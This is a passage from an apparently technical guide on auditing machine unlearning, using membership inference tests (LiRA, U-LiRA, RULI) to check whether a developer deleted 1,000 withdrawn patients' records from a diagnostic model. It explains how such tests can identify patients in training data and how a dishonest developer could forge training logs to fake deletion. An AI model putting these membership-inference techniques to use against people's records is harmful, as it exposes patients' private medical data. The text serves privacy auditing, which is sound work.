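This limit doesn't account for false flags from non-members. If the false-positive rate were exactly 0.1%, the absence of false flags would lower the limit to about 75. But the achieved rate can be lower than the nominal one, so 108 is the safer figure.

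The limit varies enormously between models. The table applies the same arithmetic to LiRA's power in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Audited model | TPR | Chance that 50 retained records all escape | Members that could remain if none of 1,000 records is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original recipe | 10.3% | 0.4% | 27 |
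| CIFAR-10, measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 25% | 108 |
| Shoppers' purchases, measures against overfitting | 0.8% | 66% | 361 |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 0.5% | 77% | 573 |
| Traffic signs, transfer learning | 0.1% | 95% | All 1,000 |

On the traffic-sign models, the test would have a 34% chance of flagging nothing even if the developer had ignored the request completely. This figure is optimistic because the thresholds were set using the true labels.

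Detections on one model are not independent either. Suppose the test's power is 4% on half of all models and 1.4% on the other half. The average is still 2.7%, but the chance that the test misses all fifty retained records rises from 25% to 31%.

A looser threshold can support a stronger statement about the whole batch. In the hospital's original audit, the test had 40% power at a false-positive rate of 1%. If that test flags only ten records, the number expected after a complete deletion, then with 95% confidence at most about 16 of the records are still members.

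This limit depends on the false-positive rate being correct. If the true rate were 0.5%, only about five of the ten flags would be false on average, and about 27 records could remain. The risk in clearing a developer is therefore that the true rate is lower than estimated, the opposite of the risk in accusing one.

### Testing whether the record is still there

An auditor who wants to conclude that a record has been removed can make "still retained" the null hypothesis. The test then clears a record if its score is too low to be plausible for a member. The auditor controls the rate of wrongly clearing retained records, and the test's power is the share of removed records that it clears.

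The lupus patient's scores average 3.5 under shadow models trained with her record and 1.0 under those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. To limit the chance of a wrong clearance to 5%, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the members' average, at about 1.86. If the developer removed her record, her score under the new model has about an 80% chance of falling below that threshold. Her score under the model in the earlier example was 3.48, so the auditor could not clear her. For the pneumonia patient, whose averages are 3.9 and 3.4, the same procedure has only a 13% chance of clearing a record that was removed.

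For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, 80% power at a 5% error rate requires the averages to be about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the auditor allows only a 0.1% chance of a wrong clearance, they must be about 3.9 standard deviations apart.

This test requires an estimate of how members score, which offline LiRA can't provide because it only has shadow models trained without the record. The auditor could train shadow models on the withdrawn records, though this raises a legal difficulty. Alternatively, the auditor could run the test on records that the developer admits to using, from patients who still consent, and count how many it wrongly classifies as non-members. Those patients would have to resemble the ones who withdrew.

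Certifying that the developer removed all 1,000 records is much harder than clearing one, because the auditor would have to clear every record separately. The auditor doesn't need to adjust the 5% error rate for the number of tests, since a false certificate would require wrongly clearing every record that remains. But even if the developer had removed every record and the test results were independent, the auditor would need 99.98% power on each record to have an 80% chance of clearing them all. Setting an upper limit on the number of records that could remain is more realistic.

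Chen and colleagues argue for their screening measure whenever a missed member costs more than a false alarm, as when a developer wants to remove unauthorised records from a training set. The measure is the true-negative rate, the share of non-members left unflagged, at a false-negative rate of 0.1%. This is the power of the reversed test when it wrongly clears 0.1% of members:

| Photographs | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new ones | Non-members cleared by LiRA | By RMIA | By modified entropy |
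|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 62% | 2.0% | 47.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 89% | 0.7% | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 81% | 76% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 11.4% |

Modified entropy is a score calculated from all the probabilities the model returns, with a separate threshold for each class. It did best here, ahead of LiRA, which is designed to identify a few members with high confidence. LiRA might have done better if Chen and colleagues had trained more than five shadow models.

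The CIFAR-100 model got nearly every training photograph right and more than a third of new ones wrong, so a mistake was good evidence that a photograph was new. Even so, after a flawless deletion of 1,000 photographs, the best test would leave 393 of them uncleared. Clearing data is harder when a model behaves similarly on training data and new data, and it can be harder when the developer starts from a pretrained model. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on CIFAR-100, modified entropy cleared 2.3%, compared with 61.2% for a model of the same design trained from scratch.

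A test designed to check deletion may still take effective unlearning as its null hypothesis. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) proposes such a test. Rejecting the null is evidence that unlearning failed, but not rejecting it does not certify that unlearning succeeded.

### Some patients are far easier to detect than others

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how much detectability varies between patients in seven clinical datasets. Two contained chest X-rays, and the other five contained mammograms, photographs of skin conditions, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records.

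For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and included either all or none of a patient's records in each model. They then compared the models' confidence in each record between the models that had trained on it and those that had not. Assuming that the transformed scores are normal, the AUC for a single record is:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) ÷ √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

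Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The lupus patient's AUC would be 0.96 and the pneumonia patient's 0.64. For a patient with several records, Knolle and colleagues used the highest AUC, since detecting any one record shows that the patient's data was used.

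In every dataset, the researchers found a small group of patients whose presence in the training data the test could detect almost perfectly, while the usual evaluation, which pools all the records, gave results close to chance. Reporting the pooled true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01% did not reveal the problem either. The models were not badly overfitted. They diagnosed patients nearly as well as published models did, and the researchers had taken steps to prevent overfitting.

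Taking each patient's highest AUC favours patients with many records, because one record may score highly by chance. But with about 100 models on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is only about 0.04, which is far too small for chance to explain near-perfect detection.

A more serious concern is that all 200 models drew their training data from the same pool. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the scores vary less than they would with fresh data for every model, which inflates the AUC. When each model trains on half of the pool, the paper's simplest correction divides the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, by about 1.4. An AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.88, and one of 0.999 to about 0.986. The correction can go too far, as it did on a set of census records, but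 patients whose AUC is just above a cut-off of 0.95 may be less exposed than they appear.

Larger models put more patients at risk. With the smallest network, none of the skin photographs had an AUC of 0.95 or more. The share was 1 in 10,000 with a larger network and 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a different and much larger type of network. It rose to 1 in 10 when the same transformer used images twice as wide and twice as high. That last increase came from changing the images, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. The share of highly vulnerable patients also rose with model size for one set of chest X-rays, though the tests were less successful there.

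Knolle and colleagues also examined the most detectable 1% of records. In the emergency data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared in this group more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Records of Black patients were 31% more common than expected, and those of patients with cancer 18% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common as expected, although the models were trained only to judge breast density. Small groups were generally over-represented among the most detectable records, but the correlation with group size was weak to moderate, so other factors must matter too.

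### What a pass based on an average is worth

Jälkö and colleagues prove that when researchers pool results over many records and models, the true-positive and false-positive rates they get are the averages of the individual records' rates. These averages can therefore hide large differences between records in both rates. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which a test detected one photograph 99.9% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for that photograph, while the average true-positive rate was 4%.

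An average of 2.7% could mean that the test has a 2.7% chance of detecting each patient, or that it always detects 2.7% of patients and never detects the rest. If the developer kept fifty patients whom the test never detects, it would certainly miss all fifty, compared with a 25% chance of missing them all if each had a 2.7% chance of detection.

The next table shows how informative an unflagged result is for patients with different AUCs, assuming scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations. The last column gives the chance that an unflagged patient's record was in the training data, if the base rate of membership is 10% and the false-positive rate for that patient is 1%.

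| Patient's AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR at an FPR of 1% | Chance of membership if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 83% | 1.8% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 98% | 0.2% |

Even with an AUC of 0.95, a test run at a false-positive rate of 1% would miss half of the models trained on that patient's record. An unflagged result is strong evidence that a patient's record was not used in training only if the patient is near the bottom of the table.

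Knolle and colleagues' results are bad news for the privacy of rare patients, but they also mean that those patients' deletions are easier to check. The audit may give a meaningful answer for a patient with an unusual condition, but a patient with ordinary pneumonia would probably pass even if the developer had kept his record. An auditor who has estimated each patient's detectability from shadow models should therefore report unflagged patients with low detectability as untestable, because an overall pass rate would mix them with patients for whom the test works.

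Knolle and colleagues want audits to report results for each patient, or at least for each record. Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning."

A missed record can also affect a patient's later care. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records shifts a model's predictions on the same person's new records, even when the person's health has changed. It warns that this could lead to misdiagnoses. An auditor also shouldn't use a withdrawn patient's newer records as known non-members, because their scores may reflect training on the older ones.

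### A weak test or a record with no influence

Even when the developer has kept a record in the training data, the test may find nothing because it is too weak, or because the record has no measurable influence on the model. Shadow models can help distinguish these cases. With 128 models trained with a record and 128 without it, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the pneumonia patient's gap of half a standard deviation would be easy to see. His record does influence the model, but one score from one model is too noisy to show it. If the two averages and spreads were indistinguishable, the auditor could say that the record had no measurable effect on that score, although it might still affect other outputs or the weights.

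There is some evidence that single records often have very little effect on what a model produces. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It examines how much a generated image would change if the training data had lacked one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist.

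Retraining a generator for every omission would have taken too much computation, so each generator averaged the outputs of several separately trained models. Each training image (or person, or artist) went to a different combination of those models. Removing one meant switching off every model that had trained on it and generating the output image again from the same random noise.

The researchers trained 24 such generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated image, they measured the largest change that any single removal could cause. These changes shrank as the training set grew, whether they removed images, people or artists. In one example from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the training image closest to the output was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged. In an experiment with black-and-white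 digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images did not change by a single pixel, whatever the researchers removed.

Averaging several models might dilute the influence of one image, so Dai and Gifford repeated the experiment with 1,282 ordinary models, retraining from scratch for each omitted image. Influence again fell as the training set grew, but they tested only sets of 256 and 1,024 images. Dai and Gifford suspect redundancy is the cause, since large datasets contain many images from which a model learns the same thing.

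The study measured changes in newly generated images, so it does not show that a membership test would fail on these models. A membership test queries the model about the omitted record itself, where any influence is likely to be strongest. The general trend also does not mean that every record is protected. Dai and Gifford note that even generators trained on about a billion images produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million.

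If the hospital finds that a record has no measurable influence on the current model, it may be able to conclude that the model no longer reflects the record, but not that the developer never used it.

### When every test must find little

Differential privacy can guarantee in advance that membership tests will have little power. It is a mathematical property of a training procedure, and developers usually achieve it by limiting each record's effect on every training step and adding random noise. If two datasets differ by one record, the probability of any training outcome with one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus δ. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give stronger protection.

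A flag is one possible outcome. Its probability is the true-positive rate if the model trained on the record and the false-positive rate if it did not, which gives the bound that Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, state for every false-positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Both rates describe one record over many possible training runs. The bound applies to every record and every test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. With δ at 0.001%, it gives these limits:

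| ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | At an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

If ε is 1 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, every test will miss a retained record at least 99.7% of the time. The definition also holds with the two datasets exchanged, so a reversed test with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a retained record can clear a removed one at most 13.6% of the time. A clean audit of such a model is therefore almost no evidence that the developer removed anything. The hospital's assurance would come from the proof that no single record can have much influence, and from the developer's other evidence that it carried out the deletion.

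At an ε of 8, the bound is too loose to be useful at these false-positive rates, though the model may still be hard to attack. Aerni and colleagues compared five defences without formal guarantees to differentially private training with too little noise for a meaningful guarantee. None of the five offered a better balance of accuracy and resistance to the attacks they tested. But this result comes from experiments with particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn it.

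The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a developer protects each hospital admission with an ε of 1, the guarantee for a patient with ten admissions weakens to an ε of 10. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with an ε of 1 for each record, some patients had AUCs above the limit this ε implies, because they had contributed several records. The researchers conclude that medical models need patient-level protection.

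Finally, the code has to be correct. Cebere and colleagues checked 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations that weakened the privacy guarantees. Their method runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, replays the same random outputs, and looks for differences in steps that should not depend on the data. It also checks whether one record can change a calculation by more than the program assumes. Membership tests can expose such errors too. If a test detected a record in 2.7% of the models trained on it, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε would have to be at least 3.3, and a developer who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong. However, estimating these rates would require many training runs, and a result within the claimed bound would not prove the claim.

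## Checking that deleted records no longer affect the model

Retraining a model without the withdrawn records takes about as much computation as training it the first time, so a developer may prefer to edit the existing model. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, known as approximate unlearning. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to raise the loss on the deleted records. Developers usually alternate it with normal training on the remaining records to limit damage to the model. If the developer of the diagnostic model did this, everyone agrees that an earlier version was trained on the 1,000 withdrawn records, and the hospital wants to know whether those records still affect the version that clinics use now.

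### Exact retraining as the target

Unlearning succeeds if the edited model behaves like one retrained from the same starting point with the same code but without the deleted records. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, so retraining this way can produce many slightly different models. The aim is an edited model that no test can tell apart from them.

A model retrained without the deleted data can still perform well on it. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, studied models that rank large American companies by how much their share prices will fluctuate over the next five days. Because a licence for price data can expire, Ye retrained the models without particular years. Models that had never trained on 2020, the year of the COVID crash, still ranked companies in that year almost as well as models that had, with a rank correlation with the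 true order of 0.51 compared with 0.55. One unlearning method instead pushes a model's predictions for the deleted year towards random noise. At its most aggressive settings, the edited models no longer resembled the retrained ones, and their correlation on a later test year fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

The target also depends on how much the deletion covers. Ye distinguishes four levels, the mildest of which forbids the developer to use the deleted prices as answers that the model learns to predict. The second level also forbids using them as inputs, the third adds a ban on calculating other features from them, and the fourth adds a ban on using them to choose the model's settings. For one architecture, moving from the first level to the second lowered the measured memorisation of 2020 data by 29%. The hospital faces a similar choice if the developer used the withdrawn records to calculate averages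 that fill in missing blood-test results. Before anyone can train a reference model, the two sides have to agree on whether those averages must be deleted too.

### Why a score near 0.5 needs a reference

Most evaluations of unlearning compare the deleted records with records that the model never used, and treat an AUC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, reports the AUC of a membership test on CIFAR-10 and counts lower values as better. If the model responds to deleted records as it does to unseen ones, the test can't tell the two groups apart. But treating this as evidence of forgetting assumes that the unseen records score as the deleted ones would after a real deletion. Lower values are also not always better, because an AUC of 0.2 separates two groups as well as an AUC of 0.8 does.

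Gulati and Wunder checked the assumption on models for which they knew the answer. They used two small language models and two collections of texts: ArxivMIA, which contains abstracts of research papers, and BookMIA, which contains excerpts from books. For each of the four combinations, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 texts, then went back to the same starting point and fine-tuned it again without 200 of them. The score for a text was its loss under the fine-tuned model divided by its loss under the original one. They compared the 200 deleted texts with 300 that neither run had used, and did all of this three times. The table gives the average AUC after exact retraining:

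| Comparison texts | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, as usually labelled | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, as usually labelled | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, from the same pool as the deleted texts | not tested | 0.523 |

The model was retrained without the deleted texts, so every figure should have been close to 0.5. On BookMIA, an auditor following the usual practice would have accused a developer who had fully complied with the deletion request.

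The comparison set was at fault. Both collections label texts by whether they were probably in the language models' original training data, which predates this fine-tuning by years. Gulati and Wunder drew their 1,000 texts from the "probably in" group and the comparison texts from the other group, and in BookMIA the two groups come from different books. Fine-tuning on 800 excerpts from one group presumably also made the model better at the other 200 from that group. When they replaced the comparison texts with unused ones from the same pool, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

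They made this repair after seeing the problem, and for only one combination. Nearly all the BookMIA excerpts also reached the models' length limit, while few of the abstracts did, so length may have contributed. Even so, if the auditor compares the withdrawn patients with patients from another hospital, retraining on this hospital's remaining patients could make the withdrawn patients' records score more like training data. A check before training might not reveal the mismatch, since the AUC on both text collections was about 0.46 before any fine-tuning.

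### Telling deletion apart from other changes

Gulati and Wunder have the auditor run the membership test on exactly retrained models before judging any unlearning method. The auditor accepts the comparison set only if the average AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55. Validating the test this way takes a few retraining runs, but not a new one for every deletion request.

The next step is to find out how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Gulati and Wunder measured change with what they call the targeted shift fraction:

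targeted shift fraction = (loss after the change − loss before it) ÷ (rise in the deleted records' loss after exact retraining)

Suppose the withdrawn patients' average loss is 0.30 under the original diagnostic model and 0.50 under a retrained one. If an edited model gives them an average loss of 0.42, the fraction is (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.6, so the edit has moved their loss 60% of the way to the target. The auditor also calculates the fraction for the retained patients, with their losses in the numerator and the same denominator, and this should stay close to 0.

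| Change to the model | Fraction for deleted texts, ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned again on all 1,000 texts with new random choices | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Updated with 200 new texts | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Exactly retrained | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly retrained, then updated with 200 new texts | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Randomness in training had little effect here, but a routine update that deleted nothing produced up to 13% of the change that a real deletion would. A slight rise in the diagnostic model's loss on the withdrawn patients since the last version could therefore be due to a routine update.

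Finally, each edited model has to meet four conditions:

1. The AUC for deleted texts against the accepted comparison set is between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. The targeted shift fraction is at least 0.5 for the deleted texts and between −0.2 and 0.2 for the retained ones.
3. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, rises by no more than 10% on both the retained texts and a separate test set.
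4. The unlearning run finishes without numerical errors or extreme losses.

The cut-offs are engineering judgements, though Gulati and Wunder fixed them before their confirmatory runs.

Exact retraining met all four conditions in all three runs with ArxivMIA and Llama. No approximate method did so in any configuration tested. These methods were gradient ascent alternating with training on the retained texts, a gentler variant called NPO, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on deleted texts and match them on retained texts.

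Gradient ascent often reached an AUC near 0.5 by wrecking the model. In one series of seven strengths, four had an average AUC in the accepted range, but all four failed the third condition, with perplexity on retained texts rising between 13-fold and 49-million-fold. A model this damaged can no longer distinguish deleted texts from any others, so someone looking only at the AUC would have called it a success.

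Averaging over runs also hid failures. One gradient-ascent setting met the second and third conditions on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none of the three had an acceptable AUC.

These results come from two small language models and short fine-tuning runs, so they don't show that the methods always fail. The retrained models also took fewer training steps than the originals (150 instead of 186), because they had fewer texts. Some of the change attributed to deletion may come from the shorter training.

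### Finding which records the developer deleted

An auditor who has both versions of a model can also try to identify which records the developer deleted. Gulati and Wunder tested this on exactly retrained models, where two detectors, one of them the change in each text's loss, had an AUC above 0.99. But they scored only three or four retained texts for every deleted one, and a typical request deletes a far smaller share. When they projected to one deleted text for every 100 retained ones, precision was only between 37% and 79%.

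The other leading detector also calculates how each text would shift the model's weights and compares that shift with the actual change between versions. It was no more accurate and took 60% longer, so the change in loss is the sensible choice when an auditor has both versions.

### Tests tailored to each record

The membership test in these audits applies one rule to every record. LiRA's advantage over such tests carries over to unlearning, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, showed with an adaptation called U-LiRA. Ordinary LiRA compares shadow models trained with and without a record, but an unlearned record fits neither description. U-LiRA therefore uses shadow models that trained on the record and then unlearned it:

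likelihood ratio = density of the score if the model trained on the record and unlearned it ÷ density of the score if the model never trained on it

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 photographs, which produced 10,240 edited models. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler test with one rule for all photographs were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two most effective unlearning methods, the simpler test's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was still two to three times the simpler test's.

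They also fine-tuned a Google language model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 special ones, including invented personal details, and then tried to remove the special ones in groups of 100. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% except on strings of random characters. With one method, those strings were hardest to detect after two rounds of unlearning. By the tenth round, U-LiRA detected them as well as it had before unlearning, because the model's loss on them had become abnormally high. If the developer pushed the lupus patient's probability of lupus down to 0.001, a test for unusually low losses would indicate excellent forgetting, but her record would stand out from those of patients the model had never seen.

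U-LiRA does not separate two questions that the hospital might ask. One is whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on a record. The other is whether the edited model treats the record as a retrained model would. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, point out that the answers can differ, because unlearning also changes how a model responds to records it never used. Their test, RULI, compares models that trained on a record and unlearned it with a different group for each question:

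| Question | Comparison models |
|---|---|
| Can an outsider tell that the record was once used? | Never trained on the record, but unlearned other records |
| Does the edited model match exact retraining? | Trained without the record and not edited |

The difference was large for a method that deletes a network's smallest weights and then trains it further on the retained data. On CIFAR-10, RULI identified 1.4% of the photographs once used for training at a false-positive rate of 1%, and was right 54% of the time overall. When the task was to distinguish the edited models from retrained ones, those figures rose to 23% and 81%. A developer using this method could fairly claim that patients whose records were deleted were hard to identify, but not that the model was equivalent to a retrained one.

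The choice of records to test can matter more than the choice of test. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to pick photographs that were easy to detect before unlearning and mixed them with photographs that were hard to detect. After unlearning with SCRUB, their own version of U-LiRA detected 1.1% of photographs chosen at random from one class at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 8.6% of those that had been easy to detect. Using RULI instead raised the second figure only to 11.8%. The hospital's auditor should therefore include withdrawn patients whose records are easy to detect in tests on shadow models, such as the lupus patient.

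The unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on the easily detected photographs that the developer was supposed to keep. Retrained models classified 96% of them correctly, but models edited by the four unlearning methods averaged 65%. A model could therefore become less accurate for patients with unusual illnesses when other people withdraw their records, and an audit that checks only average accuracy would probably miss this.

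### Cancelling differences between groups

Exact retraining should get the best possible score in any evaluation of unlearning, but an ordinary membership test doesn't guarantee this. If the deleted records are easier than the comparison records, the test will show a difference even in a retrained model. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, remove this bias by swapping the roles of the two groups.

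The test uses two groups of patients, A and B. The developer trains a model on A and the retained patients, then unlearns A, with B as the comparison set. The developer then starts again with A and B swapped. The auditor subtracts the share of comparison patients flagged from the share of deleted patients flagged in each round, then averages the two differences.

Suppose the developer retrains exactly, and in both rounds the test flags 12% of A and 8% of B because A's patients are easier to diagnose. The deleted group's rate minus the other group's is +4 percentage points when A is deleted and −4 when B is, so the average is 0. Exact retraining uses only the retained patients, so both rounds produce the same kind of model and the bias always cancels. Now suppose an approximate method leaves traces of the deleted patients. The test flags 20% of A and 9% of B when A is deleted, and 13% of A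 and 15% of B when B is deleted. The differences are +11 and +2, so the average is 6.5 points. Tu and colleagues prove that the cancellation works for any test, but that it can fail completely if the auditor instead averages over two random, overlapping divisions of the data.

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, a 2024 preprint, scores an unlearning method as 1 minus the absolute average difference, using the strongest available attack. On CIFAR-10, exact retraining scored 0.993, the best approximate method, SSD, scored 0.888, and a model with no unlearning scored 0.587. By ordinary AUC, SSD looked worse than no unlearning (0.76 compared with 0.62), so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. One argument for trusting the new ranking is that SSD was the most recent method, which is weak evidence. The model with no unlearning scored as high as it did partly because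 the attacks were weak, so a high score means only that these particular attacks failed.

The swap is a way to evaluate an unlearning method, and it doesn't work on a single finished model. The hospital's auditor would need the developer to train on the comparison patients' records as well, and those patients would have to agree.

### What a failed test leaves open

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a membership test's failure to detect a record does not show that the model has forgotten it. A test is trained to separate members from non-members, but unlearned records may resemble neither. Gradient ascent, for instance, leaves them in a state that ordinary training never produces. Hayes and colleagues' results support this argument, since a weak test missed traces that a stronger one found. Sun and colleagues' theoretical case is less decisive. Their theorem sets an upper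 limit on a test's error, and the limit rises as unlearned records differ more from the test's training examples. The theorem therefore allows for such errors but does not show how large they are in practice.

Their alternative needs no shadow models. It treats the model's internal representations of the deleted records as a mixture of members and non-members, and estimates ρ, the share that resembles non-members. Complete forgetting would mean a ρ of 100%, but the two estimators gave values between about 80% and 94% on exactly retrained models. An auditor who took these values literally would conclude that a developer who had deleted everything had kept between 6% and 20% of it. An estimate of ρ is therefore useful only when compared with the estimate for a retrained model. With the better estimator, for example, SCRUB scored between 62% and 78%, while retraining scored between 90% and 94%.

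The experiment also can't test the theory. In a retrained model, deleted records are ordinary non-members, so the difference Sun and colleagues describe doesn't arise. Because the estimates stabilize only at around 200 records, the method can't be used to answer a question about one patient.

Another approach is to measure how badly an unlearning method fails. Some methods offer a guarantee, similar to differential privacy, that limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between unlearning and retraining. When δ is 0, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^ε. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use a membership test to derive a lower bound on ε.

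The simplest version of their audit uses two groups of records. A coin toss decides which group the model trains on and then unlearns, and the other is never used. The auditor sees only the edited model and guesses which group it unlearned. For each group, the probability of a given guess can differ from its probability after retraining by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probabilities for the two groups can differ from each other by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If the auditor guesses correctly 95% of the time over very many runs, the odds of a correct guess are 19 to 1, and ε must be at least ln(19)/2, or about 1.5. With fewer runs, this lower bound on ε must be smaller to allow for lucky guesses. Using more groups makes much higher bounds possible.

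On CIFAR-100, the bound on ε was about 80 both for gradient ascent and for continuing to train on the retained photographs. An ε this large offers practically no protection. The highest bound for a method with a claimed guarantee was 142.5. The proof behind that guarantee requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The audit showed that a developer's certificate based on this guarantee would have been worthless.

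A low bound is much less informative. Two methods whose proofs do apply to neural networks passed, but for one of them the bound stayed near 0 even when its claimed ε was 100,000. This result could mean either that the method was far better than its guarantee or that the auditor was too weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues then tried two much simpler models, where they expected the bound to be closer to the claim. At a claimed ε of 100, the highest bounds were about 2 and 11. Their main theorem covers only a δ of 0, so even a high bound does not strictly refute a guarantee that allows a small positive δ.

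### Comparing groups of original and retrained models

When retraining is cheap, an auditor can see directly how well a test could distinguish the two possibilities. Ye's forecasting models took between three and 18 minutes to train. For each of 100 combinations of architecture, deleted year and test year, Ye trained ten models on all the data and ten without the deleted year, then measured how far apart they were:

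separation = (average loss on the deleted year after retraining − average loss on it before) ÷ standard deviation between models

The results ranged from −0.4 to 14.0. The two groups were often far apart after 2020 was removed, but they could overlap almost completely after a calm year was removed, even though the retrained models had certainly not used that year. The original models had memorised so little of the calm years that there was almost nothing to detect. An auditor who finds no trace of such a year in a model of unknown history therefore can't tell whether it was really deleted.

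The same audit was much weaker for single examples, each covering one company over one stretch of time. In the best case, the original model had a lower error than the retrained model on 69% of the deleted examples, compared with 50% expected by chance. The examples were also not independent, because all companies share the same market on a given day and examples from neighbouring days overlap. Treating them as independent inflated the test statistic by a factor of about 1.9 in a typical case. More examples from the same models can't remove the variation between training runs, so an auditor who wants a more precise answer has to train more models.

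### Why the model cannot prove its own history

Even an auditor with every weight of the model can't establish which records it trained on. Thudi, Jia and colleagues explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A neural network learns in small steps, each of which depends on the average effect of a small batch of records, and another batch may have nearly the same effect. A developer could replace every batch in the training log that contains the lupus patient's record with one that has nearly the same effect but doesn't contain it, and arrive at almost exactly the same weights. The new log would describe a training run that never used her record.

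A dishonest developer could therefore leave the old model unchanged and present the forged log as proof of deletion. The match is only approximate, and is presumably harder to achieve for a patient whose record has a unique effect on the model. But where the forgery works, the model's weights and behavior are consistent both with training on the patient's record and with training without it.

Despite this objection, behavioural audits can still show that a model behaves differently from retrained ones, as U-LiRA and RULI do. But a model that passes could be a retrained model, an edited one, or the old one if the records had little effect on it. If the hospital needs assurance that the developer deleted the records, it has to verify the retraining procedure. An independent observer could watch the retraining run, or the developer could commit to the list of training records before the run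 begins.

### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit that works is also a membership inference attack, usually with better access to the model than an outsider has. If anyone could submit a patient's history and find out whether it was in the training data, an insurer could learn that the patient's record had come from the hospital. The auditor should accept requests only from people entitled to the result, and keep patient-level findings out of any public report.

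Gulati and Wunder warn that an insider with both versions of the model and a list of candidate records could find out which records the developer deleted. Their detectors worked on exactly retrained models, so even perfect deletion does not protect against this. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used the differences between two versions to identify deleted records or even reconstruct them. A patient who withdraws her consent could therefore be more exposed than if she had done nothing, at least to someone who kept a copy of the old model.

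Unlearning can also expose people who did not ask for their records to be deleted. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, two leading methods made more than half of the retained photographs easier to identify as training data, and a third did so for nearly 70%. Many methods continue training on the retained records to preserve accuracy, and the model may memorise them in the process. An audit that tests only the 1,000 withdrawn patients' records would not detect this.

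Finally, U-LiRA and RULI, like online LiRA, require training shadow models on the withdrawn records, and one of Gulati and Wunder's controls repeats the original training with all the deleted texts included. The data could leak from any of these additional models. The hospital could instead ask patients who still consent to let the developer unlearn their records in a trial run. This would test the developer's method without using the withdrawn data again, but it would not show that the developer had applied the method to the 1,000 withdrawn records.

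## Auditing large models whose training cannot be repeated

Most of the checks so far depend on training more models, either to imitate the audited one or to see what a real deletion would look like. An outsider can't do this with a large commercial language model. Suppose the hospital also suspects that a technology company trained such a model on the discharge summaries of the same 1,000 patients. The company publishes neither its training data nor its code, and one training run would cost far more than the hospital could pay. Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test, present or future, can give the hospital convincing evidence here, because nobody outside the company can put a limit on the test's false-positive rate.

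### The null hypothesis and the missing models

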